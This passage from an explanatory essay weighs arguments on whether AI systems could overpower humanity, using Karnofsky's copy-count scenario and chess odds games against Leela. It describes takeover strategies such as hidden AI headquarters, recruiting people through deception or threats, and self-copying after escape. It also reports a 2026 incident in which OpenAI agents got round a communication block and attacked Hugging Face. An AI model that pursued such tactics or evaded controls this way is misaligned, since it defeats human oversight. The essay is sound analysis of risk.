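Grace doubts that people are so alike. She notes that chess programs reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997, which suggests a wide range of human skill. Vinding adds that perfect play may be only about 700 rating points above the best human. Grace also cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. If intelligence easily overcame other advantages, we would expect a bigger difference. But these people compete for jobs in the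 same economy with much the same tools, and their pay is weak evidence about a mind that could invent new tools.

### Reacting instead of predicting

Even if Barak and Edelman are right about prediction, a planner might not need to predict far ahead. Someone balancing a broom can't tell where it will be in ten seconds, but keeps it upright by correcting often. Stockfish likewise keeps its goal and recalculates after every move. A government that takes six months to respond has to predict six months ahead, while an AI that could respond within a day would need to predict only a day ahead. According to Barak and Edelman's sketch, greater ability makes a great deal of difference at short range. Grace also expects agentic AI systems, which pursue goals on their own, to have an advantage over people with tools when a strategic situation changes quickly. The advantage would be smaller wherever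 acting takes much longer than deciding, as when building a factory.

One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay also pointed out that an AI would need to find only one long-range strategy that people could not match, so arguments about what usually happens cannot rule out a takeover. Another questioned their division of jobs into short-term and long-term ones, noting that Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof, while many chief executives think mainly about the next quarter.

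Barak and Edelman also doubted that developers could train AI systems to plan over long periods. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from rewards. If the reward comes only at the end of a long task, and every step carries some risk of reaching a dead end, the system will rarely get a reward to learn from. With a 1% risk at each step, it gets through 100 steps about 37% of the time, but through 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. A system running a company also couldn't go back to an earlier point and try a different decision, as a chess program can with its moves.

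When they wrote this in 2022, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. Developers have since used it to train language models that work as agents, and by December 2026 these agents often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. That is strong evidence against the more general doubts of 2022, but weaker evidence about ten-year strategies, because software is unusually well suited to training. Developers can reset a program to an earlier state, and automatic tests show within minutes whether it works.

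### Cats, castaways and other people's help

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave the sceptics some memorable examples in a 2016 talk called *Superintelligence*. He asked how the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, could have got his cat into a carrier. Even if Hawking had spent his whole career studying cats, he could not have made an unwilling one get in. Cegłowski thought a new AI would be in much the same position, since it would be running on a server and would have to talk people into doing things for it. He added that Einstein could have grabbed the cat, but would have had to use his muscles rather than his physics. Large groups of well-armed humans can also fail to control animals, as Australian soldiers did when they tried to reduce the emu population in the 1930s.

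MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answers that an AI that needed a cat moved could hire somebody to do it. With an internet connection, it could also trade shares, phone people and rent more computers. MIRI considers people easier to influence than cats because people act on abstract ideas and can be hired or blackmailed. On the emus, MIRI argues that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side, as when people went from fighting rats with clubs to using poison and birth control.

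Barak and Edelman are more doubtful about persuasion, and mention how hard it is to talk a child out of a toy. But an AI would not need to persuade any particular person. It could try thousands and employ the few who agreed. It would still depend on human help, at least at first, and people could refuse if they knew they were working for an AI.

Cegłowski also complained that people worried about AI treat intelligence as a property of single minds. He said that if Intel's best chip designers were alone on a desert island, they would need centuries to make a microchip. Grace makes the same point with Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, and Bob, an average modern American who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes this to other people's discoveries and to the institutions that let strangers work together. Someone twice as clever as Bob would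 get a larger share of the technology that everyone else buys, rather than technology twice as good.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years. Grace observes that it took this much work even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann on the project. Lee adds that scientists such as Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard did not gain much political power. Franklin Roosevelt and then Harry Truman remained in charge, because only a government could supply the factories and the uranium.

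These examples are much better evidence against one somewhat superhuman AI than against a large population of them. Grace herself guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating, and so may gain even more from each other than humans do. They might still lack some of what Bob has, because people could refuse to let AI systems own property or hold office, and an AI's wages could go to its owner.

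### Humans with AI on their side

An AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably not be the only capable AI in the world. Barak and Edelman therefore think its rivals would be people using AI tools that have short-term goals, such as programs that write code or look for security holes, and that the usual comparison with people as they are now is wrong. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. They argue that humans would lose control only if powerful AIs with long-term goals were far more useful, in several key fields, than any AI without such goals. Otherwise people would have tools that were just as good.

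Grace expects that an AI acting on its own would keep some advantages over a person with equivalent tools, but mostly in quick, minor tasks. Similarly, being good at mental arithmetic helps a shopper find the cheapest groceries, but it helps less with buying a house because the buyer has time to use a calculator.

Lee observes that a person can easily avoid humiliation by a chess engine by running a copy of it and playing the moves it recommends. He thinks the important question is whether the best AI will be dramatically smarter than humans who take advice from the second-best. In chess, a person who copied the moves of Stockfish 18 could still expect about 44% of the points against version 19. But that person would add nothing to the play, and Barak and Edelman concede that the human half of a human-engine team is now presumably superfluous. If conflicts work the same way, people will be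 able to compete only as long as their AI advisers are on their side.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the other AIs would be loyal to people. According to Kraus, they argue that people would not know how to steer these AIs well enough to keep them loyal, and that the AIs might cooperate with one another and leave humans out. Kraus replies that aligning these systems may be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares think, and that even imperfect alignment might prevent widespread collusion.

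People could also check the advice before following it. Barak and Edelman are optimistic about this because verifying an answer is generally easier than finding it. Quantum mechanics took humanity thousands of years to discover, and undergraduates now learn it in a few terms. But according to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares say in their online resources that humans cannot tell which proposed solutions to the alignment problem are right.

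Both could be correct, because some problems are much easier to check than others. A computer could verify the long November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis because the statement to prove was exact. The claim "this strategy will leave humans in charge ten years from now" cannot be stated exactly, and if the world is as unpredictable as Barak and Edelman believe, nobody could check it in advance. They propose that leaders accept only advice that comes with an explanation in terms of something measurable, such as revenue or market share. Leaders who followed that rule would have to turn down some long-range strategies that they could not evaluate. This would put them at a disadvantage only if such strategies worked, and Barak and Edelman doubt that they would.

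## The argument that numbers and copying suffice without a large gap in intelligence

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks enough AI systems working together could defeat humanity even if they were no smarter than people. He made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. If he is right, the dispute over gorillas and chess engines matters much less.

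Karnofsky imagines AIs with human-like skill at research and planning that cooperate to overthrow humanity, and leaves aside why they would want to. These AIs can do what a person working remotely from a computer can do. He summarises Bostrom's account of a superintelligence that invents overpowering weapons, but does not rely on it.

### Counting the copies

Training an AI system costs far more than running it, so whoever can afford to make the first one can afford a great many copies. Karnofsky bases his numbers on a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumes that the first human-level system arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing power used for training could then provide

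10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of running time

A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million copies running for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves.

The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate, and using her figure would cut the number of copies to about 30 million. However, her central estimate for training is also higher than his, and he says that adopting all her central assumptions would increase the number of copies.

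*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) makes a similar estimate for an existing company. It puts the output of OpenAI's models at about 19 trillion tokens a day, where a token is a word or part of one. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute uses about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to the thinking of 80 million people. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods gives an estimate of about 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees.

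Karnofsky treats his 300 million copies as a starting point, because they could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the same machines. Companies are already doing both. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that OpenAI's spending on computing is growing threefold a year. At these rates, OpenAI could buy about 39 times as much AI work of a fixed quality each year as it could the year before. The number of copies of its best model would grow more slowly, because better models usually cost more to run.

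Putting the copies to work is harder than having them. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* gives the example of a manager at a trading firm who suddenly receives a million new staff and has to write their job descriptions and decide who reports to whom. The post also expresses doubt that so many AIs could quickly turn ideas into products that need factories, trials and regulatory approval. But it presents a takeover as plausible, and doesn't treat Karnofsky's conclusion as dependent on hundreds of millions of copies.

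### Money, hardware and a headquarters

Karnofsky accepts that the copies would be vulnerable at first, because people who realised what was happening while most of the AIs were running in a few places could attack those places or shut them down. The AIs would therefore need an "AI headquarters", his term for property where they could safely run servers and factories. He suggests that they could use promises, deception or threats to recruit people to rent servers and buy land for them. Humans would officially own the property, so the authorities might not notice anything odd. The AIs could also stay on a company's servers and appear to do the company's work. They might earn money by trading or selling research. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) lists similar requirements for an independent AI. It would have to cover its own costs and be able to move or copy itself between computers, so that no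 single party could easily shut it down.

Karnofsky thinks human-level AIs would still be dangerous if people kept them scarce. If people ran only a few, most of the world's computers would be free for other uses, and a single escaped AI could rent or break into some of those computers and start copying itself. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

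The last step is the vaguest. From their headquarters, the AIs would have to build or seize enough military equipment to defeat everyone else. Karnofsky mentions weapons research, robots with hidden back doors and attacks on computer systems worldwide, but he doesn't support these with a calculation as he does for copies.

### A slight but dependable edge

The LessWrong post *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* calls most arguments on both sides of the AI risk debate bad, but still predicts that humans will lose. It argues that an AI would only have to make good decisions slightly more consistently than any combination of humans opposing it. The post compares such an AI to an expert at a competitive game. Spectators can usually work out why the expert made a particular move, but they would still lose because the expert makes very few mistakes that an opponent could exploit.

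A slight edge wins in a different way from an overwhelming one. Stockfish can expect to win almost any single game against a human. A side with a slight but dependable edge loses often and gains a little on average, so it needs many encounters and has to survive its losses. Suppose that two sides have 100 units of resources between them, and that the loser of each round gives the winner one unit. A side that starts with only 10 units but wins 55% of the rounds will eventually take everything with probability

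(1 − r^10) / (1 − r^100) ≈ 0.87, where r = 0.45/0.55

With even odds in each round, its chance of winning would be only 10%. The size of the stakes matters as much as the edge. If each round were for everything the poorer side had left, the side with the edge would win only about 14% of the time, because losing any of the first three rounds would eliminate it. Its richer opponent should therefore try to force a few decisive encounters rather than a long series of small ones.

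This calculation keeps the odds at 55% throughout, which understates the disadvantage of having fewer resources. In war, a smaller force usually has worse odds in each battle as well, and Lanchester's laws of combat describe this effect mathematically. The odds would also change as each side learned from its defeats.

The post's own example involves a very large gap. The author supposes a rating scale, loosely based on the video game Dota 2, on which every extra 1,500 points triples a player's odds of winning. The best players are eight of these steps above an average player, so their odds in an average game would be 3^8 to 1, or 6,561 to 1. That is equivalent to an Elo gap of about 1,500 points, while a single step is equivalent to about 190.

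"Slightly" is also misleading because an AI that outdoes any combination of humans has to outdo governments with armies and AI systems of their own, so it might be far ahead of any individual. The author defines intelligence as the ability to choose what happens despite opposition, so an AI more intelligent than all of humanity would by definition be in control. But an AI that beats people at every test they set might not be intelligent in this sense.

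### When both sides adapt

People could understand opponents of roughly human ability, and would know to look for bribes, rented servers and front companies. People's countermeasures would often work for a while, as the foil strips over Hamburg did. But the AIs would adapt too. One copy could pass on what it had learned to millions of others, while a human expert needs years to train a successor. The result would depend heavily on how quickly each side responded, and the AIs might have a further advantage if they thought faster.

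In a small case from 2026, OpenAI was testing a model on tasks that were impossible without internet access, and had blocked its agents from communicating directly. According to Information Age's *1,200 AI agents went rogue inside OpenAI* (2026), the agents turned an internal software system into a message board and used it to reach the internet. Their traffic made the system unstable, so researchers rebuilt it, but in July agents found another way to set up a message board. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 attacked the AI company Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). They were trying to get past a hacking test, and nothing suggests that they wanted to overthrow anyone. But they got round a change to their environment without being far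 more intelligent than the researchers.

AIs whose only advantage at first was their numbers might not stay at human level for long. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra guesses that within a few years, removing the AIs from AI research could hurt it more than removing the human researchers. She expects that by then the equivalent of millions of researchers will be working on AI instead of thousands, and that progress will speed up enormously. If so, the AIs' numbers would soon lead to the large gap in intelligence that Karnofsky's argument was meant not to require.

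### Dependence on human workers

AI systems run on hardware that people build, power and repair. The LessWrong post *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* points out that AI chips last about five to seven years, and that replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Cotra agrees that AIs would destroy themselves if they killed everyone too early. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself if every human suddenly died.

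In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy Lee, the journalist who objected to the chess comparisons, debate when AIs might become self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now keep the world's AIs running, but thinks it more likely than not that AIs will be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. He expects cheap, durable humanoid robots to take much longer than software, and stresses how much knowledge exists only in workers' heads. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs to do this work because it is profitable, and that more capable AIs could work out the rest by trial and error.

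This dependence protects people better from extinction than from losing control. Cotra considers it plausible that AIs could rule the world while humans still did essential physical work. Lee accepts that AIs could in theory run a society by giving people orders through earpieces, ten years or more before robots could replace those people. He thinks this would take tens of millions of workers, and hopes that they would refuse. A refusal on that scale would be powerful, but the workers would have to organise it while the AIs tried to stop them. Cotra worries more about a time when AIs need only a few thousand people or fewer, since they might be able to coerce that many or find enough volunteers.

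### Whether the copies would cooperate

Karnofsky assumes the AIs would act together. He also uses this assumption to dismiss the hope that rival AIs would keep each other in check. If they all sided against humans, he argues, only the totals on each side would matter.

Current models can be bad at cooperating, even with copies of themselves. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, had pairs of models play a simple game without agreeing on a strategy first. One player sees a cat or a dog, and the other, behind a wall, has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. The first player can signal with a light, but with no agreed code, the safe choice is to give up 5 points to remove the wall and show the animal, which guarantees the pair a net 5. Pairs of different models averaged well below 5, because each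 model used its own code as if it were the natural one. Telling the models that they were playing with an identical copy made things worse. GPT-5.2 had removed the wall about 75% of the time, but now did so only about 5% of the time and otherwise always turned the light on, so its partner could not tell which animal it had seen.

These players could not exchange messages freely, and agents that can do so cooperate much better. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), some models shared intermediate results through a common store without being told to, although this does not establish that they intended to cooperate. In the OpenAI incident, agents described the "sacrifice" of individual agents as serving the "collective", according to Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026). Preventing AIs from communicating would therefore be a valuable countermeasure,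 but OpenAI tried this and the agents found a way around it.

Future AIs might not need to communicate to conspire. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* argues that superintelligent AIs that reason alike could each work out that the others would join a conspiracy and share the gains fairly. They would still have to choose the same moment to act, and the models in the cat-and-dog game did badly when they had to choose between equally good options.

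AIs might also have conflicting interests. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026) that an improved AI would threaten its unimproved original just as a smarter-than-human AI would threaten humans. This objection is stronger against plans that rely on AIs building better successors than against Karnofsky's scenario, in which the copies can all be the same.

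### Whether people would notice in time

People might discover the plan before the AIs were strong enough to carry it out. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* predicts that humans would see any conventional build-up of robots and attack it before it was complete. Rival governments would also be watching, and *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* argues that a country about to fall behind in AI might even strike first. But the same rivalry could lead governments to build fortified AI research sites with their own power supplies, which the AIs could then use as a headquarters.

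In Karnofsky's main scenario, companies openly create hundreds of millions of AI copies because the copies are profitable, so the AIs do not have to hide their numbers. Companies later put some of them in charge of robots and military drones. People would have to detect the AIs' intentions while the AIs mostly behaved well and waited. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning together.

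OpenAI had a warning of this kind. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) dates the agents' first message board to May, two months before they entered Hugging Face's servers on 9 July. The researchers who rebuilt the overloaded system had seen the board's effects, but the company later said the wider implications "were not yet understood".

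## How much extra material lets a weaker chess player beat an engine

Karnofsky's AIs use numbers to make up for a lack of superior intelligence. Sceptics hope that people could instead use their far greater resources to make up for being less intelligent. Nobody knows how large a gap in intelligence a given amount of resources can make up for in a real conflict, but chess players know roughly how this works in chess. When two players of very different strength want an even contest, they play an odds game, in which the stronger side starts with pieces missing. The results of enough odds games show how large a gap in skill a knight, a rook or a queen can make up for.

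### An amateur against Stockfish

The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tried to find out how many pieces Stockfish would have to give up before an ordinary amateur could beat it. titotal's rating was about 1100 on FIDE's scale, and Stockfish 14's was about 3549. With equal armies, the Elo formula gives the amateur an expected score of about one point in 1.3 million games. titotal set the engine to full strength, removed some of its pieces and played:

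| Missing from Stockfish's side | Usual value in pawns | titotal's results |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 9 | 1 loss in 10 games |
| Two bishops | 6 | 2 wins in 4 games |
| Rook | 5 | 1 win in about 50 games |
| Knight | 3 | No wins in a few games |

titotal's strategy was to play safely and trade pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, a full army is worth 39 points and an army without its queen is worth 30, so titotal began with 30% more material. If the two sides trade off all their bishops and knights, the totals fall to 27 and 18, and the advantage grows to 50%. Trading also removes the pieces that Stockfish needs for setting traps.

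An extra rook helped titotal much less than two extra bishops did, although the rook is usually valued at only one point less than the pair. A rook starts in the corner and often does little until late in the game. Until then, titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms, and usually lost most of the extra material before the rook became useful.

titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and had argued that the details don't matter because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". titotal replied that an amateur can beat even Stockfish with an extra queen. If people discovered a rogue AI early, it might be far more intelligent than they were but have far fewer resources. titotal concluded that some imbalance in resources is too great for any intelligence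 to overcome, and that people working with a weaker but more controllable AI might defeat a much more intelligent one.

It is hard to dispute that enough extra material lets a weaker player beat an engine, since even a perfect player loses with only a king. But titotal's figure for how much is needed, a queen, depended on the choice of engine.

### Why Stockfish is bad at giving odds

Stockfish looks for the move that works out best against perfect replies, which makes it extremely hard to beat on equal terms. When it starts without its queen, however, every move loses against perfect replies, and Stockfish does little to distinguish losses that a person would struggle to force from those that any club player could. It may even allow the trades that titotal wanted.

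*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the problem. Nobody can gain an edge over a player who chooses at random, but that player also gains no edge over an opponent who always throws rock. Throwing paper every time would beat that opponent, but they might notice and switch to scissors.

Leela Chess Zero, a free engine modelled on AlphaZero, has versions for odds games, which take this kind of risk. They avoid trades even when this means retreating a knight to a worse square, and they choose pawn structures that people have rarely played. A strong engine might punish such moves, but people often fail to. titotal had suggested that a grandmaster might do better than an engine at rook odds by picking traps that a particular opponent would find difficult. Leela's developers have given their engine some of this ability.

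The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the odds programs on his home computers, does not think they rely only on human weaknesses. Kaufman (2025) points out in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that a side that is behind should avoid even trades against any opponent, because trailing 9 to 8 is better than trailing 5 to 4. The same reasoning supports titotal's strategy of making even trades when ahead.

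The developers began with a setting called contempt, which makes Leela calculate as if its opponent will reply with weaker moves. *GM David Navara* (Sadler, 2024) describes a knight-odds match in March 2024 between grandmaster David Navara and a version of Leela with this setting. Later that year, the developers retrained Leela's neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that they used knight-odds games between Leela and another engine that imitated strong human play.

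Another improvement, in early 2025, changed how Leela calculates. Engines like Leela explore possible continuations one at a time, returning most often to moves that have worked out well for the side playing them. The longer they calculate, the closer the imagined opponent comes to perfect play. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) introduced a method that stops the imagined opponent from improving. After a set number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move, the engine freezes the proportions in which it has tried the replies so far. If the limit is five visits and the engine has tried a natural-looking mistake in three of them, it will keep assuming that the opponent makes this mistake 60% of the time, however bad the move turns out to be. The engine's own moves continue to improve as usual.

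Joshi tested the ordinary search and the new one at queen odds against the same opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Win rate, ordinary search | Win rate, search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, the engine got worse results when it searched 20,000 positions instead of 800. It had become better at finding the opponent's best reply, but it needed to predict the likely one. With search-contempt, searching more positions kept improving the results, and the odds programs gained about 150 rating points against people online.

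This complicates the argument that a much stronger side will foresee its opponent's responses. An engine that considers only the best response can waste its advantage guarding against a move its opponent would never have found. An AI fighting people from a weak position would need a good model of how they behave, including their mistakes. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they may be better able to develop such a model than Stockfish, which plays without one.

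### Results against masters and grandmasters

Results against older engines understate how much extra material a strong human needs. Joshi reports that before 2023 even the best engines could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 in odds games. Komodo Dragon had the best record of them against grandmasters at knight odds, with three wins, eight draws and ten losses over three matches. Marcogio9 reports that in 2024 the retrained Leela won 14 of 18 games at knight odds in an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Each side had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move.

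Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, played Leela at three different odds in 2025. He drew a match at queen odds in bullet chess, where each side has about a minute for the whole game. In May he played at knight odds in blitz, with three minutes each plus two seconds a move (3+2). He won the first game but finished with one win, two draws and 13 losses, including ten losses in a row. According to Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, other players in the world's top 50 had done worse against the same version, scoring 4% in 80 games without a win.

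Nakamura then took rook odds at the same speed and lost again, 9.5 to 4.5. Kaufman writes that he had expected the larger handicap to make more difference. Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 of its 3+2 games at rook odds against top-50 grandmasters since February 2025, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*.

The event in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 was a test at classical speed, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Nineteen strong players took part, and the organisers paid prizes for wins and draws so that people would play seriously. In the 31 games at rook odds, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. The human players in these games were rated from 1900 to 2463 and included two International Masters, a title one step below grandmaster. Leela ran on home computers, played up to 12 games at once on one of them and moved at blitz speed.

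The five human winners all simplified into winning endgames, as titotal had done. But they had to play almost perfectly. Nobody won with less than 97% accuracy on Lichess's measure, which compares a player's moves with Stockfish's choices, and some people lost with 90–92%. Leela usually won by creating complications until its opponent overlooked something. Leela Chess Zero notes that master-level players can usually spot such tactics if they have enough time.

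Early in 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could outscore Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela started without its queen and the human without one knight. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so Kaufman added one second per move to each player's three minutes. International Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower speed. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a FIDE blitz rating above 2700, won the prize, with a total score of 20 to 14. He lost more games than he won on his first day, and he said that earlier practice against the queen-odds program helped. The next best player, the International Master Felix Xie, scored 25 to 32, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

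| Odds | Human side | Speed | Leela's wins | Draws | Human wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 min + 10 s | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Knight | Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Rook | Top-50 grandmasters | 3 min + 2 s | 39 | 11 | 9 |
| Rook | Jerusalem players | 90 min + 30 s | 18 | 8 | 5 |

People sometimes win at these odds, and *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes how one Lichess player eventually found an opening that worked. But the handicap people need has grown quickly. In July 2025, *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded* reported that a program once expected to be an even match for certain players at knight odds was now easily beating them at two-knight odds. That December, the queen-odds program gained about another 50 points from a larger network, according to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. In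 March 2026, Kaufman announced a second prize, for beating Leela at two-knight odds in blitz, and said that winning it would probably take another player of Xiong's class.

### The price of a piece

At queen odds in blitz, a person now needs to be close to International Master strength, or about 2400, to break even with Leela. This result shows that giving every piece a fixed value in rating points is unreliable. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses this method, with Kaufman's estimate that a pawn is worth about 200 points. By that estimate, losing its queen should reduce AlphaZero's rating from about 3500 to about 1500, and any grandmaster should beat it easily.

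The rating gap that an extra piece can offset depends partly on how strong the players are. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that a knight is worth about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an International Master. He thinks an 1800 player could start without a knight against a 1400 player, a gap of 400 points, but an 1100 player could do so only against a 900 player, a gap of 200. Between average eight-year-olds, a knight may be worth 50 points. Weak players lose pieces by accident so often that starting with an extra one makes little difference. As a child, titotal often lost to their father even when he started without his queen.

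In *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level*, Hintze had Stockfish play itself at 20 depths of calculation, with 21 choices of missing pieces, and converted the results to ratings. The effect of a missing piece varied with strength, as Kaufman says, but the trend reversed at the bottom of the scale, where a missing piece made more difference to the shallowest versions than to average ones. This may be because a shallow Stockfish doesn't play like a beginner. Even its weakest version was rated about 1600, and an engine that looks only one move ahead can still detect that a piece is free to take. Hintze also had to stretch and fit the ratings heavily, so Kaufman's experience is probably a better guide to human players.

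How much extra material a weaker player needs also depends on when the extra piece becomes useful. After Jerusalem, Leela Chess Zero estimated that a knight is worth about 3 at the start of a game, a bishop 3.5, a rook 4 and a queen 8, counting the pawn in front of the king's bishop as 1. The usual value of 5 for a rook applies to endgames. This fits both titotal's trouble with the extra rook and Nakamura's surprise.

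### What extra thinking time is worth

Chess programs have always done best against people at fast speeds, and this effect seems to be larger in odds games. A performance rating is the rating that would explain a player's score against a given set of opponents. At rook odds, Leela's performance rating was 2909 in blitz against the top-50 grandmasters and 2321 in the classical games in Jerusalem. Leela moved at blitz speed in both, so the difference of about 600 points comes mostly from people playing better when they have time to think.

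That figure may be somewhat high. Leela plays as if its opponent were strong enough to score 50%, so it often allows an early draw when the opening has gone badly. Weaker players accept these draws, which lowers its rating against them. Against the titled players in Jerusalem, its performance rating was 2417, which reduces the gap to about 490 points, close to the usual estimate of 500 for the same change of speed. Many of the players were also aged 12 to 23 and were probably better than their ratings. A performance rating from only 31 games could also easily be 100 points too high or too low.

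Matches with individual players show a similar pattern. The grandmaster Awonder Liang played 14 games at knight odds. In the ten at 3+2, he drew four and lost six. The totals in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) imply that he won one and drew three of the four slower games. Joel Benjamin, a lower-rated grandmaster, then played eight classical games over three days, winning two, losing one and drawing five, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. Leela has improved since then, but these results still differ greatly from Nakamura's ten losses in a row.

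Even one extra second per move can help a person playing against an engine. People needed more than 70 moves on average to beat Leela at queen-for-knight odds, so an extra second per move gave them more than four minutes instead of three. Leela's performance rating was over 100 points higher at the faster speeds, although some of that difference came from players gaining experience before they tried the slower one.

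One forum member objected that blitz results prove little because anyone can make silly mistakes at that speed. Kaufman (2026) replied in *Queen for Knight challenge* that strong players rarely agree to long games for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in long games. He accepted that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower at long time limits. He had earlier guessed that Nakamura would be an even match at knight odds with ten minutes plus five seconds a move. Nakamura's 12.5% score in blitz corresponds to a deficit of 338 rating points, and a reader told Kaufman that nobody could gain that much from the extra time. Liang's four slower games suggest that someone could, but four games are too few to settle it.

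We can use these figures to guess how titotal would do against Leela at queen odds. titotal mentions no time limit, so blitz would be an unfair comparison. If the break-even rating is about 2400 in blitz and slow play lowers it by 600, it would be about 1800 in slow play. A player rated 1100 would then score about 1.7%, instead of 90%. This estimate is very rough, because the 600 points come from rook odds and from much stronger players. But it suggests that most of titotal's success came from playing an engine that was bad at playing without a queen.

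Even with extra time to think, the weaker player still loses at some material handicaps. People get that time only because the rules of chess make the engine wait for their move. In a contest without turns, a faster side could keep making new threats while the slower side was still thinking about the first.

### How far perfect play lies above the best human

Vinding's figure of 700 points between the best human and perfect play comes from Magnus Carlsen's record rating of 2882 and estimates of about 3600 for a perfect player. This gap is about the same as the one between Carlsen and a good amateur in the "expert" class, and much smaller than the roughly 2,500 points between Carlsen and a beginner. Vinding admits that chess is a limited game and does not represent all human abilities.

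These ratings come from level games, where strong players usually draw. When Joshi had an engine play itself with ordinary search, both sides tended to trade pieces quickly and reach a drawn endgame. A better player cannot score more than a draw if the opponent makes no serious mistake. Suppose that a perfect player wins one game in a hundred against an excellent engine and draws the other 99. Its score is 50.5%, which corresponds to a rating advantage of only

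400 × log₁₀(0.505 / 0.495) ≈ 3.5 points

The perfect player might understand far more about chess than its opponent, but level games would hardly show it.

Odds games can reveal much larger differences in skill than level games. In Joshi's test at queen odds, search-contempt raised the win rate at 20,000 positions a move from 25% to 82%. If we treat these percentages as scores, the gain is about 450 rating points against the same opponent. If Vinding's ceiling is right, no engine already close to 3600 could improve that much in level games. The extra skill is in steering a human-like opponent into mistakes, which a rating for perfect play against perfect replies doesn't measure.

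Odds results also give a crude estimate of the gap between engines and people. After Jerusalem, the Leela Chess Zero project estimated that at classical speed, knight odds make a fair match for a strong grandmaster rated about 2600, and rook odds for an International Master rated about 2400. If a knight is worth about 1,000 points at this level, Leela's full strength would be about 3600, which agrees well with Vinding's ceiling. At blitz speed, however, Leela's performance rating at rook odds was 2909. An older estimate in *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat*, a discussion started by Blass, puts a rook at 1,250 points. Adding the two gives a full strength at blitz of about 4160, more than 1,400 points above the average rating of the grandmasters Leela played.

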